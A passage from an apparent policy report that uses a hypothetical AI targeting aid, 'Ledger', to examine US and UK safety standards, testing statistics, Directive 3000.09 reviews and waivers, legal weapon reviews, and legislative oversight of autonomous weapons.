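| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: needs someone or something else to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
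| 4. Influential: informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, which is the amount of analysis and testing the software needs. Index 5 requires none. At index 4, the developers must run tests aimed specifically at safety. Index 3 requires more thorough tests and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) explains that if the developers complete this work, they use the results to reassess the original hazard.

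Code analysis can find faults that tests would almost never trigger. Whitford's *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* (2015) gives the example of a command that blocks a weapon from firing for 20 seconds, until a timer lifts the block. If a new blocking command arrives just as an old timer runs out, the program can process the new command, then finish the old timer's routine and lift the new block. The weapon can then fire moments after somebody ordered it not to. Ledger's ten-minute expiry also depends on a timer, so it could have a similar fault.

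Finally, a named official must accept any remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Under the Pentagon's 2015 acquisition instruction, a programme's manager could accept low and medium risks, a more senior executive had to accept serious ones, and only the service's acquisition chief could accept high ones. The Pentagon has since revised the instruction. *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), dates the latest revision to April 2026, so the officials' titles may have changed.

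A programme may also skip the required work, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk as high at index 1, serious at 2, medium at 3 or low at 4, and someone must sign for that risk. Whitford reported that programmes often stopped their analysis after assigning the index and tested only the requirements they had labelled "safety". At best, that is the work required for index 3. If the software is at index 1 or 2, an official must then accept a high or serious risk without knowing its size.

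The 2012 text is still in force, with one amendment. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes this amendment, Change 1, which the Pentagon issued on 27 September 2023 to bring civilian harm into the standard. It defined civilian harm and listed measures against it among the requirements that a programme may have to include in its specifications. The plan behind the change mentioned features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch. Hales lists no change to the matrix. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that two further revisions, F and G, might follow. Neither seems to have appeared, since catalogues in 2026 still listed the version with Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current.

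### Ledger's place in the matrix

Ledger's maker would probably classify it as influential, because it supplies information and an officer decides. Combined with a catastrophic hazard, that classification gives an index of 3. The ministry would have to analyse the requirements and architecture and test thoroughly, but nobody would have to examine the detailed design or the code.

The standard's definitions don't really support this label. They restrict influential software to "safety-related" information, and define safety-related as involving only marginal or negligible harm. Information that can get someone killed is "safety-critical", a term that appears in category 3. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), written for the US Navy's weapon safety office, concludes that category 3 is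 the safest possible category for software that supplies such information when an error could be catastrophic. Ledger's index would then be 2. But the matrix has a box for influential software with a catastrophic hazard, and a programme short of time has an obvious reason to use it.

Category 3 requires the system to have several independent safeguards against each hazard. Ledger's main safeguard is the officer. The officer is independent of the software only if they have enough time and evidence beyond the picture that misled it. If the officers accept nearly every wrong proposal, Ledger in effect determines what the battery fires at, and it belongs in category 2 or even category 1. Both of those categories have an index of 1 for a catastrophic hazard.

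| How the officers' check works | Category | Index | Risk to sign for if the ministry skips the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assumes that it works | Influential | 3 | Medium |
| Officers catch most planted errors, and other safeguards back them up | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | Serious |
| Officers have time to step in but catch few errors | Semi-autonomous | 1 | High |
| Officers approve whole lists without looking | Autonomous | 1 | High |

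Ledger's code is the same in all four rows. The category also affects who decides whether to accept the risk. Under the 2015 instruction, the programme's manager could have accepted the medium risk in the first row, while the high risk in the last two would have gone to the service's acquisition chief. A manager who has to deliver on time and within budget shouldn't be able to keep that decision by assuming the officers are attentive.

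The standard does not require anyone to measure how well a human check works, which is a serious gap. The monthly test with planted errors would provide that measurement. The ministry would have a fair argument for category 3 if officers caught 45 of 50 errors, but not if they caught one in six, as Ledger's hurried officer did.

Even a good catch rate isn't enough by itself. The Department of Defense ranks safeguards from most to least effective: removing the hazard through design, reducing it through design, engineered devices that interrupt a mishap, warnings, and procedures and training. It says programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone where the harm could be catastrophic or critical. An officer's review is closest to a procedure, so Ledger needs at least one safeguard that still works when the officer is tired, such as a program that blocks any fire order for a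 point within 500 metres of an inhabited building.

The matrix can produce an autonomy limit. If the ministry can do only the work required for index 2, it has to keep Ledger in category 3. Every condition that keeps Ledger there then becomes a term of the limit, including the images an officer must open, the maximum number of proposals per hour, and the block on fire orders. If the catch rate falls, the ministry must either do more work or give Ledger less to do.

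### Unsafe control actions

The matrix shows only how much analysis Ledger needs. To identify what could go wrong, engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer wrongly registers a landing and so disables a thruster in mid-air, although the software works exactly as its designers specified.

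Thomas (2020) divides the method into four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands whom and what information comes back. Next, they identify commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Finally, they work out what could cause a controller to give one. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it when safety requires it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

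For Ledger, the ministry would list at least two losses. The battery could kill civilians or friendly soldiers, or an enemy gun could survive and fire on the brigade. Without the second loss, the safest version of Ledger would be one that never proposed anything. The control structure runs from the ministry, which sets the terms, through the brigade commander and the targeting officer to the battery. Ledger supports the officer by turning drone images into proposals.

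In one unsafe control action, the officer sends a fire order too long after the last image. Ledger may propose a vehicle from an image that is almost five minutes old, and the officer's acceptance then lasts another ten, so the battery could act on an image taken almost 15 minutes earlier. The acceptance also lapses once the vehicle has moved 200 metres, but Ledger can detect this only while a drone has the vehicle in view.

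People can reach the target in the meantime. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers the 500 metres from the nearest inhabited building in about six minutes. If the battery needs 90 seconds to aim and the shells take 30 seconds to land, the last image must be less than four minutes old when the officer sends the order, or a villager could have reached the target unseen. The present limit allows nearly four times as long. A car travelling at 36 kilometres per hour covers the same distance in 50 seconds, so no expiry time would protect the people in it. The ministry would have to require a drone to watch the approaches until the guns fire, and let the officer cancel the order until then. A car that set out after the guns fired could not reach the target in the 30 seconds before the shells land.

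Another unsafe control action is that Ledger doesn't withhold a proposal when people live close to the target. Suppose a family fleeing the fighting moves into an empty farmhouse. Ledger's map still shows the house as uninhabited, so Ledger proposes a launcher parked 100 metres away, and the officer, who sees the same map, accepts it. Every part of the system has worked as intended. Requiring the map to be less than 30 days old reduces the danger, but a family that moved in since the last update would still be missing from it. A better limit is for Ledger to treat every building as inhabited unless somebody has recently watched it and found it empty. The brigade would miss some genuine targets, and the ministry has to estimate how many, because it has listed surviving enemy guns as a loss.

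Neither limit requires anyone to know how often the software fails. In their thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021), both serving US officers, argue that the Pentagon's risk matrix overlooks hazards that nobody can quantify. They propose a version that rates the effectiveness of safeguards instead of the probability of a mishap. But STPA depends heavily on the imagination of the people who carry it out, and a team that never thinks of the family in the farmhouse won't find the limit that protects it.

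### Safety cases and the 13 dimensions

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It puts all this work into a form that people outside the project can check, as they must be able to do. A main claim rests on smaller claims, and those rest on evidence. For Ledger, the main claim might be that the system rarely leads to a strike on a civilian vehicle by day within the mapped zone. Three smaller claims could support it: the software makes few errors in those conditions, officers catch most of those errors, and a separate program blocks fire near inhabited buildings. If the officers miss too many of the planted errors, the second claim fails and any reader can see that the main claim needs new support.

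Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based framework of this kind for fielding the Pentagon's AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. The danger is that a project team writes the argument to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe anyway. Ledger's safety case therefore needs a reviewer whose job is to find flaws in it, and who works for neither the company nor the ministry's programme office.

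A reviewer also needs to know which subjects the argument should cover. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, collected concerns about autonomous systems from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They started with 4,641 entries, removed duplicates and unsuitable items, and arrived at 565 questions in 13 groups, which they call dimensions. Most of the questions have a yes or no answer. An engineer can rewrite one as a contract requirement, and a commander can use the same question in a checklist before an operation. The dimensions are theirs, while the questions about Ledger are invented:

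| Dimension | A question about Ledger |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Do the company and the brigade mean the same thing by "armoured vehicle"? |
| Continuity of legal accountability | Who is responsible while one shift hands over to the next? |
| Degree of autonomy | Can the commander tighten the limit in the middle of an operation? |
| Necessity of autonomy | Does Ledger find guns that analysts would miss? |
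| Command and control | Can the officer shut Ledger down if it behaves strangely? |
| Presence of protected persons and objects | Can Ledger recognise an ambulance? |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Where did the training images come from? |
| Operational audit logs | Does the log show which images the officer opened? |
| Human-machine teaming | Does the officer have enough time to exercise judgment? |
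| Test and evaluation adequacy | Did the tests include smoke, snow and decoys? |
| Autonomy training and education | Do the officers know Ledger's current error rate? |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | Do the test results still apply in the next valley, or next season? |
| Civil and natural rights | What happens to drone footage of people's homes? |

The list makes it harder to forget a subject, but 565 questions also encourage people to answer mechanically. Stumborg and colleagues chose not to rank the questions because their importance varies with the operation. They point out that only two of the documents mentioned recognising an act of surrender, which matters in many situations. They also removed concerns that nobody could measure, test or act on, and concerns that autonomy had not introduced. Out-of-date target records, like the one reportedly behind the Minab strike, were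 a problem before autonomy, so a list compiled this way could miss them.

### What testing can show

Test results often support weaker conclusions than they seem to. Suppose Ledger gets all *n* independent trials right. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

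After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on Ledger's failure rate is 1 percent. At 60 proposals a day, that rate would allow about four wrong ones a week. Testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to show that Ledger fails less than once in 10,000 cases, and about three million to show that it meets the standard's "improbable" level, generally less than one in a million. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials.

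The trials also have to be independent of each other and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred pictures of the same ten vehicles may provide little more evidence than ten trials. An overall figure also may not hold for every condition. If only 30 of the 300 trials took place at dusk, the bound for dusk is 10 percent.

The ministry can use this to derive the operating envelope. It sets an acceptable failure rate, calculates how many trials without a failure would show that Ledger meets it, and permits Ledger only in conditions where it has passed that many. If the target is 1 percent and Ledger has passed 300 trials by day but only 30 at dusk, it may work only by day. If the army wants longer hours, it can pay for another 270 trials at dusk and see whether Ledger passes them.

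Rare targets cause the same problem for Ledger as rare missile attacks did for the Patriot crews in 2003, and it can be much worse. Suppose 2 percent of the objects a classifier processes are targets, and it detects 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. Out of 10,000 objects, it flags 190 of the 200 targets and 490 of the 9,800 other objects, so only 190 of its 680 alerts, or about 28 percent, are right.

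Human approval would help, but perhaps not enough. If officers reject 90 percent of the false alerts and accept every correct one, they approve 49 wrong targets along with the 190 right ones, so about one strike in five hits the wrong object. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent for nine in ten alerts to be right before review.

The share of correct alerts also changes when the enemy moves. If most of the launchers leave and targets make up only 0.5 percent of objects, about 9 percent of alerts are correct, even though the software works as well as before. A limit based on this calculation would raise the minimum score, or suspend proposals, when other intelligence suggests that few targets remain.

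### Learned software and changing conditions

Nagy and Sivapragasam doubt that engineers can apply the standard fully to software that learns from data. Engineers can read conventional code and test its branches one by one. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, so its code reveals little about how it will behave, and even a small network has too many possible inputs to test them all. They conclude that completing the index 1 work for such software would probably be impossible. They study the problem using an invented system of two robots that carry hazardous packages to one particular person, where delivery to anyone else counts as a catastrophic mishap. The robots recognise the recipient with a neural network trained on synthetic images.

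This is a weakness in the standard, but it hardly justifies giving learned software more autonomy. Engineers who can't do the work that index 1 demands have no basis for letting the software operate at that level. Nagy and Sivapragasam similarly recommend that developers ask whether they need learned software at all, reduce its autonomy where they can, and justify in writing any autonomy that remains, stating whether a person or conventional software could check it.

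Conventional software is often a better check than a hurried officer, who does little to reduce Ledger's autonomy in practice. Engineers can thoroughly analyse a small program that blocks any fire order that lacks a valid acceptance, even if nobody fully understands the network that recognises vehicles.

Engineers are also developing safety methods for learned software. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, sets out 14 level-of-rigour tasks for AI across five stages of development. The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) advises aircraft programmes on certifying AI that supports safety-critical functions. However, Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) found that rules for testing AI were not standardised and often lacked the necessary terminology. The Department of Defense calls it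 "imperative" to develop system safety further for autonomous systems and AI.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what Ledger will meet, but an enemy can choose what Ledger sees. Even a large number of error-free trials doesn't show how Ledger will perform against a trick the testers didn't try. If enemy soldiers learn that Ledger misses launchers covered in hay, they will cover all of them that way. They might also disguise launchers as farm trucks, and a brigade that responds by lowering the minimum score will then receive more proposals to attack real farm trucks.

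Testers can only respond by continuing to test. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) recommends that the Pentagon make testing a process that starts with development rather than a single event. The standard already requires officials to accept a risk again if field experience shows it is higher than they thought.

Ledger's monthly audit of 100 random proposals could make this automatic. If the ministry has accepted an error rate of 5 percent, it should expect about five errors a month. At that rate, ten or more would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so the ministry could decide in advance to tighten the limit whenever an audit finds at least ten. If the true rate had tripled to 15 percent, the audit would detect this more than nine times in ten. But the brigade could shell many farm trucks before a monthly audit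 was complete. A weekly audit of the same size would react faster but would need about four times as many analysts.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

No calculation can determine how much risk to civilians is acceptable. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as what the responsible authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", which identifies who decides but gives no basis for the decision. The severity scale doesn't help either, because its highest category is catastrophic. An error that kills one farmer gets the same index as one that kills 150 people in a school or one that destroys $10 million of equipment and hurts nobody.

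The standard does give some of the people at risk a "user representative", which must agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk. When a system enters service, this is a command that represents its users. For tests and demonstrations, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the danger. Neither command represents civilians like the family in the farmhouse. Nagy and Sivapragasam list everyone with an interest in a weapon's safety. They describe the victim of a mishap as unaware of the hazard, and the programme manager as accepting the risk because of pressure to meet a military requirement.

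Safety analysis can at least make this decision explicit. With the classifier described above, and officers who catch 90 percent of its false alerts, the official would have to accept in writing roughly one wrong target for every four right ones. That is much harder to sign than a statement that a human reviews every target. The ministry could also require the agreement of someone who represents civilians, perhaps from the staff who investigate civilian harm, and send the decision to a minister if that person refuses.

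## Limits that armed forces set for themselves

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires approval from three senior officials before development of a weapon that selects its own targets, and from three before fielding. It names these officials and lists what they must check. The directive has mattered more since the Pentagon began telling suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their AI, because without suppliers' restrictions, the Pentagon's own policy is the main limit left beyond the law of war.

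### The senior review

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part in both reviews. The third official changes, and so does the standard of proof:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
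| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations with the actual interface, training and doctrine confirm it |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests, including enemy interference | The results, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Failures | The design keeps them unlikely and limits their effects | The protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
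| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Before development, the officials also check that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A working group advises them. Its members come from the officials' offices, the Joint Staff, and the Pentagon's lawyers, AI office and operational testers. All members must be federal employees or serving military personnel.

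If Ledger's army followed these rules and wanted to change the one setting that prevents Ledger from sending fire orders itself, it would need both approvals, because Ledger and its batteries would then form an autonomous weapon system. The army would have to show, for instance, that Ledger stops an engagement when a vehicle leaves the mapped zone and still works when the enemy covers launchers with hay.

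The directive doesn't specify how many errors are too many. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee how minimum thresholds are set. Two sets of officials could therefore both follow the rules and reach opposite decisions about Ledger from the same test results.

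### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Both kinds of defensive weapon must allow an operator to step in, and may target only equipment. The automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can qualify as defence against sudden or massed attacks.

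The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher quoted by the news site Breaking Defense, says the one for uncrewed vehicles depends heavily on the word "defending". In his example, a robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself, and could fight any tanks it met. The tanks count as equipment, although they have people inside. The revision also exempted networked defences located away from the base they protect. Such a weapon still counts as operator-supervised if its remote operator loses the link, because the definition depends on whether it was designed to allow supervision, not on whether the link works at that moment.

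The service that wants a weapon makes the initial decision on whether it is exempt. It has to document its reasons, but asking the working group for advice is optional. Ledger's army might argue that its batteries are defending the brigade's headquarters against a rocket attack. That argument would be weak, since Ledger looks for launchers many kilometres away that may not have fired, but the officers making it would be in a hurry to field the system.

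Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define the term or set an expiry date for a waiver. However, a waiver doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon, train its operators and review its legality.

### How often the Pentagon has used it

In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, seven years after the directive first appeared. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, the Pentagon said it couldn't comment on specific weapons. It still says little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*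 (2026). No later figure appears to be public.

This makes the review hard to judge. It may have discouraged the services from proposing risky weapons, or it may have made no difference because they could easily stay within the exemptions. It may also have been too obscure to use. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 version it wasn't clear whom a programme should talk to. The 2023 version added a flowchart and the working group, which several experts thought would make approval easier.

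Just Security found no reports that the United States fields offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no direct Pentagon denial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any leading AI model in an autonomous weapon.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the new version should keep pace with AI, respect the chain of command, and fit a wider policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The same policy calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. A weapon that fires without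 waiting for human approval could meet that definition. The memorandum doesn't specify what human role the new directive should require.

The memorandum also requires a yearly review, which is reasonable. The Pentagon's usual rule is to reissue, update or cancel a directive every ten years, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date after six months. But yearly reviews also give officials under pressure more opportunities to loosen limits. The memorandum orders a classified annex, so outsiders may see only part of the new rules.

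Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risks, and warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces after such an incident, which gives an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive probably doesn't cover. He requested answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego about a week before that deadline.

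Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

It isn't yet possible to say who was right, because no revised directive is public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it.

### Hegseth, the commanders and the new command

News coverage in 2026 contrasted Hegseth's enthusiasm for military AI with the caution of some senior officers. In January, Hegseth said he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, later told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*.

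Hegseth and Bradley differ in emphasis more than they openly disagree. Hegseth was objecting to limits set by suppliers, and Bradley did not insist that a person approve each target. Bradley could imagine AI determining what to hit in the future, provided that people are confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in April that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part" of US warfare (Defense One, *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare*, 2026). But the confidence Bradley wants takes time to build, and Hegseth may accept less of it in order to move faster.

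President Trump made the strictest public statement. According to Good Morning America, he told Time magazine in early April that a human would always make lethal decisions. Directive 3000.09 is looser, because it allows a weapon that senior officials have approved to choose and attack targets. NSPM-11, which Trump signed two months after his statement to Time, does not include his rule.

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants it in place by October 2027, with "service-like authorities" and a closer link between buying drones and using them. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The published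 wording does not mention limits on autonomy.

The command will probably influence such limits anyway. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments and Special Operations Command design and test autonomous weapons, train their operators and submit the weapons for senior review. A command with similar powers would presumably take on these duties, and could write a requirement, buy the weapon, decide whether it is exempt and use it. Putting users and engineers together should help them find faults sooner. It also makes the people who check a weapon less independent of the people who want it, so an independent senior review becomes more important. The new command needs legislation, but the memo notes that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

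### Legal reviews of software that keeps changing

Armed forces also check whether a new weapon is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether forces can aim the weapon at a specific military target, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty bans it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it has conducted legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton, *Winning by the Rules*, 2026).

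Whether a weapon is lawful can depend on the circumstances, so reviewers can approve it with conditions, which become part of its operating envelope. They could find Ledger lawful in open country but unlawful in a town. "Means or method of warfare" is also broader than the directive's "weapon system", so a state could reasonably review Ledger when it is used for decision support, though lawyers disagree about whether it must. But an Article 36 review covers the weapon and its expected use, not each attack. It would probably not have prevented the Minab strike, where the missile worked and the target record was reportedly wrong. States also run these reviews themselves and don't have to publish the results.

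Legal reviews, the Pentagon's senior review and ordinary testing draw on much of the same evidence, and software can change before anyone finishes collecting that evidence. Wood and Hamilton point out that forces have good reason to retrain a model on recent data from the war zone, but that testing the new version can take longer than producing the next one.

Suppose Ledger's maker retrains it every two weeks, and the ministry needs eight weeks to review a version. By the time the ministry approves one version, the maker will have released four newer ones. If the ministry then reviews the latest, the brigade will always be using software that is between eight and 16 weeks old, and three out of four versions will go unreviewed. Using old software is a serious problem if the enemy has meanwhile learned to hide its launchers. But skipping the reviews is worse, because a retrained model may recognise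 hidden launchers better and also mistake more farm trucks for launchers.

Wood and Hamilton propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which would be free to ignore their advice. Review would then run alongside development, so a company could learn early that a design has a problem. This would probably save a lot of rework, but final tests would still be needed because, as Wood and Hamilton note, even a small change to the training data can significantly alter a model's behaviour. An adviser who helped to shape a product also shouldn't approve it.

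A ministry could save more time by sorting updates by what they might change. It could keep several thousand test images that Ledger's maker has never seen and test each new version on them. A new version could enter service within days if it made no more errors than the approved version in each permitted condition. A new target category, sensor or season would still need a full review.

The comparison has to be with the version the reviewers approved, not the one before the latest update. If each of ten updates raised Ledger's false alerts by 5 percent, no single increase would look important, but together they would raise false alerts by 63 percent. As written, the directive handles this fairly well, since its test is whether a modified weapon differs substantially from what senior officials approved, but somebody still has to keep measuring the difference.

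### The British rules

The UK's internal rules cover more kinds of software. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, not only to weapons, so a tool like Ledger would fall under it even if it only supported decisions. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it applies the rules. Britain has also ratified Additional Protocol I, so its legal reviews of new weapons are a treaty obligation, not just a policy.

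British policy has some of the same weaknesses as the American directive. It rules out weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", but the Ministry of Defence decides what is appropriate. The people who apply JSP 936, the ministry's policy on AI, also work for the organisation that wants the software, and the ministry can rewrite the policy without a vote in Parliament.

### The case for leaving it to the military

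Commanders know things that no company or legislature can learn in time to act on. If farmers near Ledger's zone start the harvest early, the brigade commander can use the rules of engagement to double the 500-metre distance that evening, before a parliament could schedule a debate.

Commanders have also often used less autonomy than their weapons allowed, as the US Navy does with Aegis and the Army did with Patriot after the friendly-fire losses of 2003. Just Security cites the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone, as another example. Its earlier versions could pursue a selected target without a data link, but operators mostly flew them manually until the final dive.

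The directive supports this kind of restraint. US commanders may restrict a weapon further for a particular mission, but they need senior approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. An autonomy limit should be easier to tighten than to loosen, as it is here.

Commanders also have to live with the consequences of their strikes. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told SecurityWeek that the public often underestimates the military's caution. Commanders want to strike at scale, but they also want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrongly identified targets.

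This argument is most convincing when errors hurt the commander's own side, as the Patriot errors did. If Ledger mistakes a tractor for a launcher, the brigade loses a few shells and may never learn of the mistake. Gallego's warning about bases and airspace also gives commanders a selfish reason to protect civilians, but mainly in friendly countries, because civilians in enemy territory have no such access to withhold. Publicity can partly make up for this weaker incentive. US Central Command reportedly tightened its targeting procedures after Minab, but few wrong strikes get nearly as much attention.

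### Self-review, secrecy and speed

In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI capabilities don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The guidelines had existed for years, and the public learned of the lapses from Congress's auditors, which shows why an outsider has to check compliance. The lapses don't prove that any of these weapons is unsafe.

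Armies have a good reason to hide the exact terms of a limit. If the enemy knew that Ledger never proposes targets within 500 metres of an inhabited building, it would park its launchers next to houses. Armies have much less reason to hide how many weapons went through senior review, how many received waivers and how many a service declared exempt. An enemy can't exploit those totals, and the Pentagon published one of them in 2019.

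The pressure for speed has grown. In January 2026, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force. In the autumn he issued orders to speed up the purchase and fielding of weapons against drones. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth issued a corrected version of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

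Speed is easy to justify for weapons that shoot down attack drones, because a drone may arrive within minutes and these weapons usually endanger fewer people than ones that search for targets on the ground. Rivals are also moving quickly. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator.

Almost any weapon can seem urgent during a war, which is when officers have the least time to check it. Wood and Hamilton warn that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of accidents, some of them deadly. Before removing a step from the review, the Pentagon should have to name the accident or failure the step was meant to prevent and explain what will prevent it now.

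### The five tests

"The military" includes people in very different positions, so it helps to assess Ledger's brigade commander and its defence ministry separately:

| Test | Brigade commander | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the terrain and how tired the officers are, but little about the model | Can test the model and compare brigades, but hears of local changes late |
| Incentives | Wants fast strikes and no friendly fire | Wants to keep up with rivals and avoid a scandal |
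| Legitimacy | Acts on authority delegated by the government | Answers to an elected government, but not to the people near the zone |
| Accountability | Superiors can dismiss or prosecute the commander | Mostly investigates itself, often in private |
| Enforcement | Can stop using Ledger at once | Controls the software and the approvals, but can waive its own rules |

The commander is the best person to tighten Ledger's limit but a poor choice to loosen it, because the pressure to loosen it will be greatest in the middle of a battle. The ministry is better placed to loosen the limit, as Ledger's terms already provide. Unlike a supplier, the ministry can see the logs, run new tests and discipline officers who break the rules.

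The ministry's weakness in setting its own limits is that it can make exceptions without telling anyone else. Each time it loosens or waives a limit, it should have to report the change, the reason and an end date to a body that has security clearance and doesn't depend on the ministry for its budget or promotions. Urgent changes could still take effect immediately, as long as the ministry reported them within days.

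## Limits set by national legislation

A defence minister who signs a directive can also rewrite it, and President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. A statute binds later ministers until the legislature changes it. It can also require a ministry to report information it would prefer to withhold, and it can give outsiders a remedy in court. Anthropic won its case in San Francisco partly because Congress had defined "supply-chain risk" in law, so Judge Lin could check the Pentagon's decision against that definition.

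### The duty to report waivers

Congress has so far mostly demanded information about autonomous weapons. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days whenever it waives the senior review mandated by Directive 3000.09. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09.

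The strikes on Iran lasted about 40 days, so with a 30-day reporting deadline, Congress might not have learned of a waiver issued on the eleventh day until the strikes were over. The committees also have no veto over waivers, so they can only ask questions or try to pass another law.

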